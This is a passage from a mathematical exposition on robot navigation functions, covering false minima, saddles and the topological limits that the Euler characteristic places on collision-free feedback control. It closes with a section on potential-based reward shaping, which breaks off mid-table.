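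Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described a related problem at doorways, where the repulsive forces from the two sides can combine to push the robot straight away from the opening. They drove a 125-kilogram robot down a narrow corridor at 0.8 metres per second, and a sudden change in the corridor's width set off oscillations that ended in a collision. They gave up potential fields altogether. A proof that a cost has no false minima does not cover such oscillations, which depend on the robot's speed, steering delay and sampling time.

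### Four properties of a navigation function

In *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, Rimon and Koditschek (1988) looked for a cost function that would bring a robot to its goal from almost every starting point and could also serve directly as a controller. They called a cost function φ with values from 0 to 1 a navigation function if it has four properties.

The first is that φ is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. An analytic φ can come from a single formula, which can be differentiated to get the controller without any rules for switching between cases. Rimon and Koditschek admitted that their preference for analytic functions was "ideological". LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, requires only that φ have two continuous derivatives.

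The second property is that φ has exactly one minimum, at the goal. This rules out false minima, but it requires the free space to be connected, because a continuous cost has a minimum in every separate piece of the space.

The third property is that every critical point is nondegenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives there has no zero eigenvalue. This rules out plateaus, where descent has no direction to follow. Nondegenerate critical points are isolated, and only a set of starting points with zero volume leads to a nondegenerate saddle. Together with the second property, this gives almost global convergence. Isolated critical points would be enough for a robot that follows the gradient exactly, but Rimon and Koditschek imposed the stronger condition to simplify the proof that a robot with mass ends up in the same place.

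The fourth property is that φ equals 1 everywhere on the boundary of the free space and is lower inside. This matters because a robot with mass can overshoot the goal, which Koditschek illustrated with a spring on a line segment. In an example where the segment runs from −0.5 to 1 and the goal is at 0, the potential at position q is ½q². A robot released at rest from 0.9 starts with an energy of 0.405, but the potential at the left end is only 0.125, so with little friction the robot crashes into that end.

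A uniform height prevents this. If the motors apply the force −∇φ plus some damping, the total energy φ + ½v² of a robot with unit mass and speed v never increases. A robot released at rest inside the free space starts with energy below 1, so it never reaches the boundary, where φ = 1. The forces also stay finite, whereas Khatib's repulsion grows without limit near an obstacle, beyond what any real motor could supply.

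### The formula and the theorem

Rimon and Koditschek constructed such a function for a round room with round obstacles, which they called a sphere world. The room has radius r₀ and its centre at the origin. Obstacle j has centre q_j and radius r_j. Each boundary has its own function, which is zero on that boundary and positive on the free side:

β₀ = r₀² − ‖q‖² for the outer wall, and β_j = ‖q − q_j‖² − r_j² for obstacle j.

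Their product β = β₀β₁…β_M is positive in the free space and zero on its whole boundary. With D = ‖q − q_d‖ for the distance to the goal q_d, the navigation function is

φ(q) = D² / (D²ᵏ + β)^(1/k),

where k is a positive whole number that the designer tunes. At the goal D = 0, so φ = 0. On any boundary β = 0, so φ = D²/D² = 1.

The formula is built in three stages. The first forms the ratio D²ᵏ/β, which is zero at the goal and infinite on the boundary. The second replaces this ratio x by x/(1 + x), which brings the values into the range from 0 to 1. The third takes the k-th root, because the second derivatives of D²ᵏ vanish at the goal for k above 1, and the root restores an ordinary bowl shape there. Koditschek identified the step that avoids spurious minima as multiplying the obstacle functions, whereas Khatib had added potentials.

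The theorem requires the goal to lie inside the free space and the obstacles to lie inside the room without touching each other or the outer wall. Under these conditions, there is a number N such that φ is a navigation function for every k ≥ N.

The main part of the proof has two steps. Both use the ratio D²ᵏ/β, which has the same critical points as φ between the goal and the boundary, because φ rises whenever the ratio does. Setting the gradient of the ratio to zero and comparing lengths gives

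2k/D = ‖∇β‖/β.

The first step pushes the critical points towards the boundary. Where every β_j is at least ε, the right-hand side cannot exceed a fixed bound, while the left-hand side grows with k. No critical point remains in that region once k is larger than

N(ε) = (1/2ε) · max D · (max ‖∇β₀‖ + … + max ‖∇β_M‖),

where each maximum runs over the whole room.

The second step shows that the critical points close to an obstacle are not minima. Rimon and Koditschek computed the second derivative along the obstacle's edge. One part of it shrinks with β_j and becomes negligible near the obstacle. The rest has the sign of an expression that is at most

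‖q_d − q_j‖ · (√(r_j² + ε) − ‖q_d − q_j‖).

This is negative when the goal lies outside a disc slightly larger than the obstacle, a condition that holds for small enough ε. The cost therefore decreases in both directions along the edge. A separate argument excludes critical points near the outer wall, and another shows that the remaining critical points are nondegenerate.

### A saddle behind a round obstacle

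Take a room of radius 4 with one obstacle of radius 0.5 at the origin, a goal at (−2, 0) and k = 3. The product is

β = (16 − x² − y²)(x² + y² − 0.25).

The gradient of β points along the line through the origin, and the gradient of D along the line through the goal. They can cancel only where these two lines coincide, which is on the x-axis. There the condition for a critical point is

6/(x + 2) = 2x/(x² − 0.25) − 2x/(16 − x²).

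Its only solution in the free space is x ≈ 1.19, on the far side of the obstacle, where both sides equal about 1.88.

To classify this point, it is easiest to use the logarithm of the ratio, L = 6 ln D − ln β. It rises and falls with φ, so at a critical point its second derivatives have the same signs as those of φ. Across the axis,

∂²L/∂y² = 6/D² − (∂²β/∂y²)/β ≈ 0.59 − 1.58 = −0.99.

Along the axis, the attraction contributes −0.59 and the obstacle and wall together contribute 2.62, for a total of 2.03. The mixed derivative is zero by symmetry. The point is a minimum along the axis and a maximum across it, so it is a saddle. A robot that starts exactly on the axis behind the obstacle comes to rest there, but any sideways nudge sends it around either side of the obstacle to the goal. Rimon and Koditschek knew that such a saddle must remain, for topological reasons explained in the next section.

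Increasing k moves the saddle toward the obstacle, as the first step of the proof predicts. The saddle lies at x ≈ 2.33 for k = 1 and at x ≈ 0.65 for k = 10, close to the obstacle's edge at 0.5. The bound N(ε) is very conservative. In this room it equals 48/ε, so it guarantees a saddle as close as the one at k = 10 only when k is more than 280.

With this single disc, every k works because the second derivative across the axis, −4k/(x(x + 2)²), is negative at any critical point behind the disc. Several obstacles whose factors interfere with one another require a larger k.

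### Flat obstacles

The same calculation explains why the formula can fail for obstacles of other shapes. At a critical point directly behind an obstacle, the second derivative of L to the side is

(‖∇β‖/β) · (1/D − 1/R),

where R is the radius of curvature of the contour of β through that point. For large k the critical point lies close to the obstacle, and R is close to the radius of curvature of the obstacle's far side. The point is a saddle if R is smaller than the distance to the goal, and a false minimum if R is larger. The exponent k does not appear in the comparison. For a disc, R is always smaller because the goal lies outside the disc. For a straight wall R is infinite, as in the example of the U, where the summed potential fails the same comparison.

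Suppose an ellipse 2 long and 0.5 thick replaces the disc in the room above and lies across the line to the goal. Its obstacle function is β₁ = 16x² + y² − 1. With k = 3, the critical point moves to exactly (1, 0).

| Obstacle at the origin | Critical point behind it | Second derivative of L along the axis | Second derivative of L across the axis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 0.5 | (1.19, 0) | 2.03 | −0.99 | Saddle |
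| Ellipse, 0.5 thick and 2 long | (1, 0) | 1.90 | 0.67 | False minimum |

No other k helps. For every k there is a point behind the ellipse where φ is lowest along the axis. The second derivative across the axis is larger there than

(32x/(x + 2) − 2)/(16x² − 1),

which is positive everywhere on the axis behind the ellipse. The far side of the ellipse has a radius of curvature of 4, but the goal is only 2.25 away from it. Even with a very large k, the goal would have to be more than 4 away for the false minimum to become a saddle.

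Paternain and colleagues derived general conditions for convex obstacles. They also replaced D² with any strongly convex attraction f₀, for example the height of a hill turned upside down, which lets a robot climb towards a summit whose position it does not know. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest second derivatives of f₀ in any direction, and let μ be the smallest second derivative of an obstacle's function β_i. Their condition is that at every point x on the obstacle's boundary,

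(λ_max/λ_min) · ∇β_i(x)·(x − x*)/‖x − x*‖² < μ,

where x* is the goal. If it holds for all obstacles, a large enough k gives a navigation function whose minimum lies as close to x* as desired. The minimum is exactly at x* when f₀ is zero there.

The left-hand side is negative on the side of the obstacle that faces the goal, so only the far side can violate the condition. For an ellipse with half-length r, half-thickness b and its centre at distance d from the goal, the condition simplifies to

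(λ_max/λ_min) · (r/b)² < 1 + d/r.

A disc with the ordinary attraction D² always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is 1, but an infinitely thin obstacle never satisfies it. For the ellipse in the table, the condition is 16 < 1 + d, so the goal must be more than 15 away. This is much stricter than the curvature comparison, under which 3.75 from the centre is enough at large k. Paternain and colleagues state that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

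A lopsided attraction can cause the same failure as a flat obstacle. In one of their examples, a disc of radius 2 has its centre at (−4, 0), the goal is at the origin and f₀ = x² + 3y². Both sides of the condition then equal 3. With k = 10, the robot ended in a false minimum behind the disc, because the steep attraction towards the x-axis held it in line with the disc. When they moved the disc to (0, −4), the robot reached the goal, although the numbers in the condition were the same.

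They also ran sets of 100 simulations in a room of radius 20, with elliptical obstacles centred about a distance d from each axis. When the conditions held, k = 2 was enough for d = 10, but d = 6 needed k = 7 and d = 3 needed k = 15. They then violated the ellipse condition for every obstacle, and 99% of the runs still reached the goal at each spacing. The starts and goals were random, so few runs would have had an obstacle lined up with the goal in the way that creates a trap.

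### Deforming one room into another

The formula causes the false minimum behind the ellipse, and the room itself does have a navigation function. One way to construct it is to deform the room smoothly into a sphere world and use the cost φ from there. Suppose h maps each position q in the real room to a position h(q) in the sphere world, sending the goal to the goal and each boundary to a boundary. If h and its inverse are both analytic, then φ(h(q)) is a navigation function for the real room.

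By the chain rule, the gradient of the new cost is Jᵀ∇φ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of h. Since J is invertible, this gradient is zero exactly where ∇φ is zero. At such a point, the matrix of second derivatives changes from H to JᵀHJ, which has as many negative eigenvalues as H. Minima and saddles therefore keep their type.

Rimon and Koditschek constructed such deformations for star-shaped obstacles. An obstacle is star-shaped if it has a centre from which every ray crosses its boundary exactly once. All convex shapes meet this condition, as do many others. Near each obstacle, the map shrinks or stretches the space along these rays until the obstacle becomes a disc. Smooth switching functions, one per obstacle, blend the separate maps into one. Each function equals 1 on its own obstacle's boundary and 0 on all the others. By a theorem given in Koditschek's review, the blend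 is a valid deformation once a second tuning parameter is large enough.

Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, then covered obstacles made of several overlapping stars. Lines drawn between the centres of overlapping stars must form a tree, without closed loops. The method removes the outermost stars of each tree, one layer at a time, until only single stars remain. A U made of three overlapping bars forms such a tree, so the shape that traps Khatib's robot can have a navigation function. The 1990 version also allows sharp corners, where φ only has to be continuous.

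For still more general spaces, the proof shows that a potential exists but gives no formula. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987) used topology to argue that a flat region with arbitrary fixed obstacles should have a potential with a single minimum. Koditschek later reported the stronger result, surprising to him, that a smooth navigation function exists on every compact, connected, smooth space with a boundary. This covers robots that have to turn to fit through a gap, whose free space has an extra dimension for the angle. In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) also derive existence from the mathematician Stephen Smale's work.

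Smale had developed ways to simplify a smooth function by cancelling its critical points in pairs. In a connected space, the basin of a false minimum must meet another basin at some saddle. If the saddle has only one downhill axis and a single descending path leads from it to the false minimum, reshaping the function nearby can remove both points. Repeating this leaves one minimum. The result implies that a potential function can in principle guide the robot to the goal from almost everywhere whenever a path to the goal exists. But cancelling the points requires a detailed description of the whole space, and Koditschek left the construction as an engineering problem.

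*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* gives another way to construct a cost without false minima in a known environment, using harmonic functions. The value of a harmonic function at any point is the average of its values on a circle around that point, so no interior point can be lower than all its neighbours, however cluttered the room is.

### Columns and beams in three dimensions

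Deformations take a lot of computation and have to be designed for each environment. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (Lang and Rimon, 2026) therefore applies the original formula directly to rooms with balls and cylinders, such as a parking garage with columns. A cylinder's flatness along its length does not produce a false minimum, because one downhill direction is enough to make a critical point a saddle, and the robot can always slide around the curved side.

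Lang and Rimon also allow obstacles to overlap in pairs. Where two surfaces meet, the robot needs an escape direction that runs along both, and in three dimensions the curve where they intersect provides one. If the two obstacles are cylinders, Lang and Rimon require equal radii and axes that cross at right angles. They exclude triple intersections because no direction runs along all three surfaces, and the pocket between them can hold a false minimum. In a plane, even two overlapping discs leave no escape direction in the notch between them.

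In their simulations, reaching the goal depended strongly on k. In a room with ten obstacles, 3 of 15 starts led to false minima at k = 9, and all 15 reached the goal at k = 11. In a truss built from 36 balls and cylinders, all 100 starts ended in false minima at k = 10, and all 100 reached the goal at k = 40.

A large k has a cost of its own, because φ becomes extremely flat wherever D is greater than 1. In the room with the disc, φ at the saddle is 0.995 for k = 3, but for k = 10 it is only about a billionth below 1. A robot that follows such a slight slope barely moves. Lang and Rimon therefore also tried taking the k-th root before squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1, which gives

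ψ = D²/(D² + β^(1/k)).

This function has the same critical points but keeps its slope. At the same saddle with k = 10, it equals about 0.86. In the ten-obstacle room with k = 11, every robot that followed ψ arrived within 80 seconds, while some that followed φ took more than 900 seconds.

The other remedy is to need a smaller k. Lang and Rimon merged the functions of two obstacles into

β_i + β_j − (β_iᵖ + β_jᵖ)^(1/p), with p > 1,

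which is zero on the boundary of the combined obstacle. After they had merged all 36 parts of the truss in this way, k = 10 was enough for all 100 starts. In the ten-obstacle room, merging everything lowered the required value to 2. They suggest that this happens because N(ε) contains one term for every obstacle function, so that fewer functions mean a lower bound.

### What the designer has to know

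For a sphere world, the formula requires the goal and the centre and radius of every obstacle. The designer also needs a large enough value of k, but does not have to search for a route, as one would to compute the shortest-route potential. Trees of stars require more information, including a function and a centre for every star, the pattern in which the stars overlap, and bounds such as how far each star can be thickened before it touches one it should not. Rimon and Koditschek called the assumption of perfect information "obviously unrealistic" and left the problem for later work.

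The proofs also assume that the free space is connected, which a designer may not know. Koditschek remarked that with this method, the only way to find out whether the robot can reach the goal is to run the robot and see whether it arrives. LaValle notes that the method is also hard to apply correctly to robots with many joints, because the equations describe the obstacles and the connections between free regions only indirectly.

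Some later methods need less information. In one, by Paternain and colleagues, the robot finds k itself. When it stops somewhere other than the minimum, it raises k by one, takes a small random step and continues its descent. If their condition holds and the robot can handle a large enough k, it reaches the minimum in finite time. In the room with the ellipse, where no k works, a robot caught behind the obstacle could raise k up to its limit without removing the false minimum.

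They also proved convergence for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves and multiplies only the functions of those it has come near. This robot must still learn an obstacle's full shape as soon as it gets near, for example by fitting a circle to the visible part of a tree trunk. *Local Navigation-Like Functions for Safe Robot Navigation in Bounded Domains* (Farivarnejad, 2024) drops this requirement for convex obstacles. Its robot measures its own position and heading, and the direction and distance to the nearest point of each obstacle within range, but does not know the obstacles' shapes or locations. Each boundary has a separate potential that depends only on the robot's position and its distance from that boundary.

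## Proofs that some stopping points cannot be removed

The saddle behind a round obstacle moves as k grows, but no value of k removes it. Every smooth cost that is highest on the boundary has at least one saddle for each hole in the free space. One proof of this counts critical points. Another follows a loop of starting positions around an obstacle and applies to every continuous controller without memory, including those that do not descend a cost. Neither proof implies that a connected room must have a false minimum.

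### The Euler characteristic

To compute the Euler characteristic χ of a flat region, divide the region into points, edges and faces. Each edge must begin and end at a point, and each face must be a patch without holes whose border consists of edges. Then

χ = points − edges + faces.

*Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) uses the general rule for spaces of any dimension: χ is the number of cells of even dimension minus the number of cells of odd dimension. χ does not depend on how the space is divided into cells. Drawing an edge across a face adds one edge and one face, and placing a new point on an edge adds one point and one edge, so neither changes χ.

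A round room without obstacles needs one point on the outer wall, one edge that follows the wall back to that point, and one face, so χ = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An obstacle would leave a hole in the face, which an extra edge from the outer wall to the obstacle repairs. Each obstacle thus adds one point and one edge for its own boundary, plus the connecting edge, and lowers χ by 1. For a room with M separate obstacles,

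χ = 1 − M.

The obstacles can have any shape, because stretching the room does not change the number of cells. However, χ depends on whether they touch the outer wall. In the five-by-four room, the inner wall stands on the bottom edge, and the free space is a bent strip with χ = 1. A second gap, at the bottom of the inner wall, would make it a free-standing obstacle and lower χ to 0.

### Counting critical points by flooding

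Let φ be a smooth cost with nondegenerate critical points that equals 1 on the whole boundary and is lower inside, as a navigation function is. Treat φ as the height of a landscape, and let water rise through the ground to the same level c everywhere, so that it covers the points where φ ≤ c. Between critical points, the rising water only stretches the flooded area. At a minimum, a new pool appears, which adds 1 to the χ of the flooded area. At a saddle, two arms of water meet, and the strip that joins them acts like a new edge, which subtracts 1. At a maximum, the water closes over an island, which adds a face and therefore 1. When c reaches 1, the water covers the whole free space, so

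minima − saddles + maxima = χ.

If the goal is the only minimum and the room has M obstacles, this becomes 1 − saddles + maxima = 1 − M, or

saddles = M + maxima.

There are therefore at least M saddles, and every maximum brings one more.

The count is valid only if the cost meets the boundary condition, which requires it to be constant along the walls. The straight-line cost in the five-by-four room is not constant there, so the count leaves out the false minimum at (2, 1).

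One can find every critical point of Rimon and Koditschek's cost function in some simple rooms. The table uses k = 3 and a room of radius 4. The first two rows use the disc and the ellipse from the previous section, with the goal at (−2, 0). In the third row, the goal is at the centre, between two discs of radius 0.5 centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0).

| Obstacles | χ | Minima | Saddles | Maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
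| One disc | 0 | Goal | (1.19, 0) | None |
| One ellipse | 0 | Goal and (1, 0) | (0.11, 1.69) and (0.11, −1.69) | None |
| Two discs | −1 | Goal | (3.05, 0) and (−3.05, 0) | None |

The rooms with the disc and the ellipse have the same χ, and both designs satisfy the count, with one minimum and one saddle for the disc (1 − 1) and two of each for the ellipse (2 − 2). A single obstacle therefore requires one saddle but no false minimum. The false minimum behind the ellipse comes with an extra saddle, so there is one saddle on each side of the obstacle, and a trapped robot would have to climb over one of them to get out.

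With two obstacles, a designer who gives up nondegeneracy can merge the two saddles into one "monkey saddle", a point from which three valleys run down instead of two. This point counts as −2, so the total is still −1. This leaves only one stopping point besides the goal, but no design reduces that number to zero.

### Headings, orientations and rooms with height

If a robot only needs to face the right way, its possible headings form a circle. A circle consists of one point and one edge, so χ = 0. A cost on a circle has no saddles, so it must have as many maxima as minima. For example, the cost (1 − cos θ)/2 is lowest at the desired heading θ = 0 and highest at the opposite heading, where its slope is also zero, so a robot that starts there does not turn. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) gives a pendulum as the physical example. Continuous feedback cannot bring it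 upright from every position, but feedback with a single jump can.

In higher dimensions, a critical point counts as +1 if it has an even number of independent downhill directions and −1 if it has an odd number. In *Some Applications of Natural Motor Control*, Koditschek (1991) designed a controller that turns a satellite to a chosen orientation. The cost has four critical points, one at the goal and the others half a turn away about each of three perpendicular axes. They have zero, one, two and three downhill directions, so their sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, the Euler characteristic of the space of orientations. The satellite reaches the goal from all orientations except a set of zero volume.

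The surface of a sphere has Euler characteristic χ = 2. In the simplest system that *Feedback stabilization of quantum ensembles* covers, the possible states form the surface of a sphere, and feedback can bring every state to the target except the one directly opposite it. In the larger systems, χ − 1 "antipodal" states remain, and no smooth feedback can remove the obstruction they cause.

The number of downhill directions also determines how large a set of starting positions leads to a saddle. A ball floating in a three-dimensional room raises χ from 1 to 2, so a cost with one minimum needs another critical point that counts as +1. The simplest choice is a saddle with two downhill directions, and the starting positions that lead to it form only a curve. A column from floor to ceiling lowers χ to 0, as it would on a floor plan. The simplest choice is then a saddle with one downhill direction,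 and the starting positions that lead to it form a surface behind the column. Both sets have zero volume, but a robot moving around the room is much more likely to cross a surface than to hit a curve.

### A loop of robots

The flooding argument applies to controllers that follow the slope of a cost. The second proof covers controllers that do not follow the slope of any cost, such as one that also pushes the robot sideways around obstacles.

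Suppose that a closed ring of point robots surrounds the obstacle, with one robot at every position on the ring, and that a continuous controller brings all of them to the goal. Because the goal is stable, robots that start close enough to it remain close, so after some finite time the whole ring lies in a small disc around the goal, away from the obstacle. The ring then winds around the obstacle zero times. But it wound around the obstacle once at the start, and the controller moved it continuously, without tearing it or dragging it through the obstacle. The number of windings is a whole number, so it cannot change during such a motion. At least one robot must therefore fail to reach the goal.

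More generally, the basin of a stable point, the set of starting positions it attracts, is always contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a single point. Following the controller brings every position in the basin into a small disc around the stable point, and that disc can then be shrunk to the point. A room with a free-standing obstacle is not contractible, so the entire room cannot be the basin of one stable point.

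The ring argument shows that some robot fails to arrive, but that robot might circle forever instead of stopping. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which Kvalheim and Koditschek also use, extends the count to continuous controllers in general. If the controller points inwards everywhere on the boundary and has only isolated stopping points, the theorem assigns each stopping point a whole number, and these numbers add up to χ. A stable goal in a flat room contributes +1. With one obstacle the total is 0, so there must be another stopping point, even if the controller makes robots circle the obstacle.

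A robot that does not have to stop at a single point can do better. Kvalheim and Koditschek give an example of motion that settles on a circle. In the plane, it follows

ṙ = r(1 − r²), θ̇ = 1,

where r is the distance from the origin and θ the angle around it. Every starting position except the origin leads to the circle r = 1. If an obstacle covers the origin, a robot can reach this patrol route from everywhere, because the free space and the route both have one hole.

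### Who proved the obstruction, and for which controllers

Roboticists trace the result to Koditschek's 1987 paper, *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*. Rimon and Koditschek credit that paper with the argument that no smooth vector field takes every point of the free space to the goal. In his 1989 review, Koditschek called it "hopeless" to look for a smooth controller that does so without memory or changing over time, except in very simple spaces such as a line segment.

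The underlying fact about basins is older. *Stability and stabilization* attributes it to the mathematician John Milnor, in the stronger form that a smooth deformation can turn the basin of a stable point into ordinary Euclidean space. Koditschek's satellite paper relies on a version of it. Later papers on robot navigation start from the obstruction. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) states it for continuous feedback in any free space that does not have the shape of Euclidean space. *Hybrid Feedback for Autonomous Navigation in Environments with Arbitrary Convex Obstacles* (Sawant, Berkane and colleagues, 2021) concludes that potential-based methods can offer almost global convergence at best. Kvalheim and Koditschek extend a related test, Brockett's condition, which a later section covers together with barrier functions.

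Each of the conditions on the controller matters. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates continuity with a dog that wants to reach a motionless cat on the other side of an obstacle. The dog goes left from some positions and right from others, so its decision must change abruptly somewhere. Shortest-route controllers have this discontinuity. Behind a disc, the slope of the shortest-route length and the direction of travel both change abruptly along the line where the two ways round are equally long. On a grid, the robot can pick either way when it meets a tie, so it reaches the goal from every cell. The robot can also remember which way it chose, and a later section compares such controllers with memoryless ones.

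### Connected and disconnected rooms

In the five-by-four room, χ = 1, so no saddle is necessary. A deformation can turn the bent strip into a round room without obstacles, where Rimon and Koditschek's formula has no critical point except the goal. The trap at (2, 1) therefore came entirely from choosing the straight-line potential.

In a connected room with free-standing obstacles, the obstruction means that some starting positions must fail, but the existence theorem from the previous section guarantees a navigation function that limits them to a set of zero volume. Every false minimum in such a room is therefore avoidable in principle, even if finding a better cost function takes a great deal of geometry. For elliptical obstacles, Sawant and colleagues describe a controller that removes the restriction on flatness by using second derivatives to treat the region near each obstacle as if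 the obstacle were round.

False minima are also unavoidable when the free space consists of separate pieces. Suppose a door closes the gap in the five-by-four room. Any potential function has a lowest value among the eight cells on the left, so a robot that starts there and descends the cost must stop in one of them. The same holds for every continuous cost in a continuous room, because a continuous function always reaches a lowest value on a closed, bounded piece. If the cost is highest on the boundary, this lowest value lies in the interior, and a whole region of starting positions leads to the false minimum.

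The free space in a room depends on the size of the robot, so a designer may overlook that it is disconnected. Koditschek gives the example of a round robot, whose centre moves like a point among obstacles thickened by the robot's radius. A robot with a radius of 0.5 metres cannot pass through a 0.8-metre gap in a wall, so for its centre the two sides of the wall are separate pieces, even though a map shows an opening. LaValle's definition in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* avoids this difficulty by requiring a single minimum only on the piece that contains the goal, so it gives no guarantee for a robot that starts in another piece.

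| Free space | What every smooth cost that is highest on the boundary must have | Starting positions that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, connected, no free-standing obstacle | A minimum, which can be the goal | None |
| Flat, connected, M free-standing obstacles | At least M saddles | A set that can have zero volume |
| Several separate pieces | A minimum in every piece | Every position in the pieces without the goal |

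### Whether a set of zero volume matters

In the room with one disc, the starting positions that fail form the segment of the x-axis between the obstacle and the outer wall. A robot placed at random lands on this segment with probability zero, so an engineer might ignore it.

Robots that start near the segment do reach the goal, but they can take a long time. Close to the saddle, the slope is nearly zero. Under the controller ẋ = −∇φ with k = 3, a small distance y from the axis grows according to

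ẏ ≈ 0.0052y,

where 0.0052 is the size of the second derivative of φ across the axis. Growing tenfold takes ln 10/0.0052, or about 440 units of time. A robot that starts beside the saddle, 0.001 from the axis, therefore needs about 880 units to drift to a distance of 0.1. With any time limit, the robots that arrive too late fill a strip around the segment, and this strip has a positive area. Raising the limit by 440 units makes the strip about ten times narrower near the saddle, but never reduces it to nothing.

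Part of this delay comes from the choice of formula. With the rescaled cost ψ from the previous section, the same tenfold growth takes only about 43 units. A robot that moved at constant speed in the direction of steepest descent would leave the neighbourhood of the saddle quickly, but its direction would no longer be continuous at the saddle.

A designer can also move the saddle. If a smooth deformation twists the room around the obstacle and leaves the goal and the boundaries in place, composing φ with it gives a new navigation function whose saddle lies elsewhere, perhaps where the robot seldom starts. But the ring argument applies to any closed loop that winds around the obstacle once, so every such loop contains at least one starting position from which the robot fails to reach the goal, whatever the design. A robot that patrols around the obstacle until someone calls it back passes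 through such a position on every lap, and it returns slowly if the call comes when it is near that position.

The failing positions do not enclose any part of the room. Rimon and Koditschek point out that a set of zero volume cannot cut off part of the free space, because the robots behind it would have to end at a saddle or a maximum, and these do not attract whole regions. In the room with the disc, cutting along the segment leaves one connected piece without a hole, and that piece is the basin of the goal. Kvalheim and Koditschek describe the general case in the same way, saying that when the space has the wrong shape, a controller can attract everything to the target only after a "cut" is removed from the space.

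Random disturbances can push a robot off the cut. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) uses this effect in a controller that pulls the robot straight towards the goal with strength αD, where D is the distance to the goal, and adds random motion in proportion to D². Near the goal, the pull outweighs the noise. In a flat room, the function ½D² falls on average wherever D is below α/2. Far from the goal, the noise keeps the expected time to reach any small disc around the goal finite. Together, these properties guarantee that the robot converges to the goal with probability one from every starting position in a connected room, without a navigation function.

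The circle of headings shows why this is compatible with the obstruction. If the same sequence of random pushes acted on robots starting at every heading, it would move the circle continuously onto itself, so at every moment some robot would face away from the goal. Which robot this is depends on the pushes, so for a robot whose starting heading is chosen in advance, the probability that it still faces away tends to zero over time.

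The guarantee sets no common time limit. It also does not keep the robot clear of obstacles, because in the model the robot can touch a boundary and is then reflected back inside. The straight pull also creates traps behind non-convex obstacles, and Elamvazhuthi warns that the robot may then be metastable, staying in one part of the room for a long time before the noise drives it out.

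## What the theorems together rule out for shaped rewards

The two sets of theorems together rule out a shaping term that both provably keeps the best policy and frees a learner from every local optimum on the way to it. The combined results and worked examples below are derivations from the published theorems, except for steps proved in a named paper.

### The crease in the optimal value function

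Topology imposes no limit on a decision problem with finitely many states. Suppose the inner wall of the five-by-four room has a second gap at the bottom, so that the wall stands free. In a continuous room of this shape, a navigation function would need a saddle. On the grid, the cells (1, 4) and (2, 4) are each equally far from the goal through either gap. V* is 0.59 in (2, 4) and 0.66 in the next cell on both routes, so a greedy robot moves to a higher value whichever way it goes, and it still reaches the goal from every cell.

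The length of the shortest route is also a good guide in a continuous room, although it is not smooth where two routes are equally short. LaValle's *Navigation functions* allows potentials that have no gradient at some points, as long as every direction of travel derived from them leads to the goal.

Suppose a room has a disc of radius 0.5 at the origin and the goal at (−2, 0). From (2, 0), directly behind the disc, the shortest routes around the two sides are both 4.13 long. If the robot moves a small distance t to either side, the route around that side becomes shorter by 0.25t. The route length therefore has a sharp ridge along the tie set, the part of the axis behind the disc. For a robot that moves one unit per time step and receives 1 at the goal, V* is 0.9 raised to the route length, so it has a sharp groove in the same place, called the crease. Near (2, 0), the best directions of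 travel on the two sides of the crease differ by 29 degrees.

A smooth approximation must round off the crease. Let α be the robot's angle from the axis, measured at the centre of the disc. Behind the disc, the route length contains the term −0.5|α|, and replacing |α| with √(α² + w²) for some small w makes its slope continuous. The sideways slope on the axis is then zero, so a robot that starts there heads straight for the disc. The slope along the axis is √(1 − 0.25/x²), which falls to zero at the disc's edge, x = 0.5, so the robot stops at this flat point. A smaller w lets robots beside the axis move away from it faster, but the flat point remains for every w above zero.

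Other ways of smoothing the cost can move the places where a robot gets stuck but cannot remove them all. Under any continuous controller, a robot must fail to reach the goal from at least one starting point, by the ring argument. A robot that keeps descending a cost cannot circle forever, so if the downhill direction never points into a wall, the robot that fails must come to rest at a point away from the goal where the cost is flat.

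A neural network that estimates V* is continuous, so it also rounds off the crease. Using this estimate as Φ in potential-based shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But if the learner's own policy is a continuous function of position, without randomness or memory, the ring argument applies to the policy itself, and no reward, shaped or unshaped, can train it to reach the goal from every start.

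### Two gates and an unchanged landscape

Let J(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. Potential-based shaping changes it to

J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where E averages over the starting states. The second term does not contain θ, so the shaped curve is the old one moved up or down. Every peak, valley and plateau stays where it was.

The consequence is easiest to see with a single decision. A robot walks towards a wall with a heading x, which it draws from a normal distribution with mean θ and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1. If x lies between −0.6 and −0.4, it arrives at a gate that pays 1. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it arrives at a gate that pays 0.5, and elsewhere it receives nothing. A second step then ends the attempt, whatever the robot does. The expected return is

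J(θ) = P(−0.6 < x < −0.4) + 0.5 · P(0.4 < x < 0.6).

The best choice is θ = −0.5, which has a return of 0.68. Gradient ascent from θ = 0.2 instead climbs to θ = 0.5, where the return is 0.34, and stays there. The slope at θ = 0.2 is 0.27, and almost all of it comes from the right gate, because the robot reaches the left gate about once in a billion attempts. The lowest point between the two peaks is at about θ = 0.009, and every start between that point and the right gate also ends at θ = 0.5.

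Suppose the designer knows that the left gate is better and sets Φ(x) = −2|x + 0.5| along the wall, with Φ(s₀) = −1 at the start. The shaping reward for the first step is γΦ(x) + 1, which is highest at the left gate. For the second step it is −Φ(x), or −γΦ(x) after discounting, so the total is 1 for every heading. Gradient ascent from 0.2 therefore still ends at the right gate, as it does for any other Φ. The last column of the table shows what happens if the designer instead adds −2|x + 0.5| as a bonus and never subtracts it.

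| Mean heading θ | Task reward only | With potential-based shaping | With the bonus −2\|x + 0.5\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (left gate) | 0.68 | 1.68 | 0.52 |
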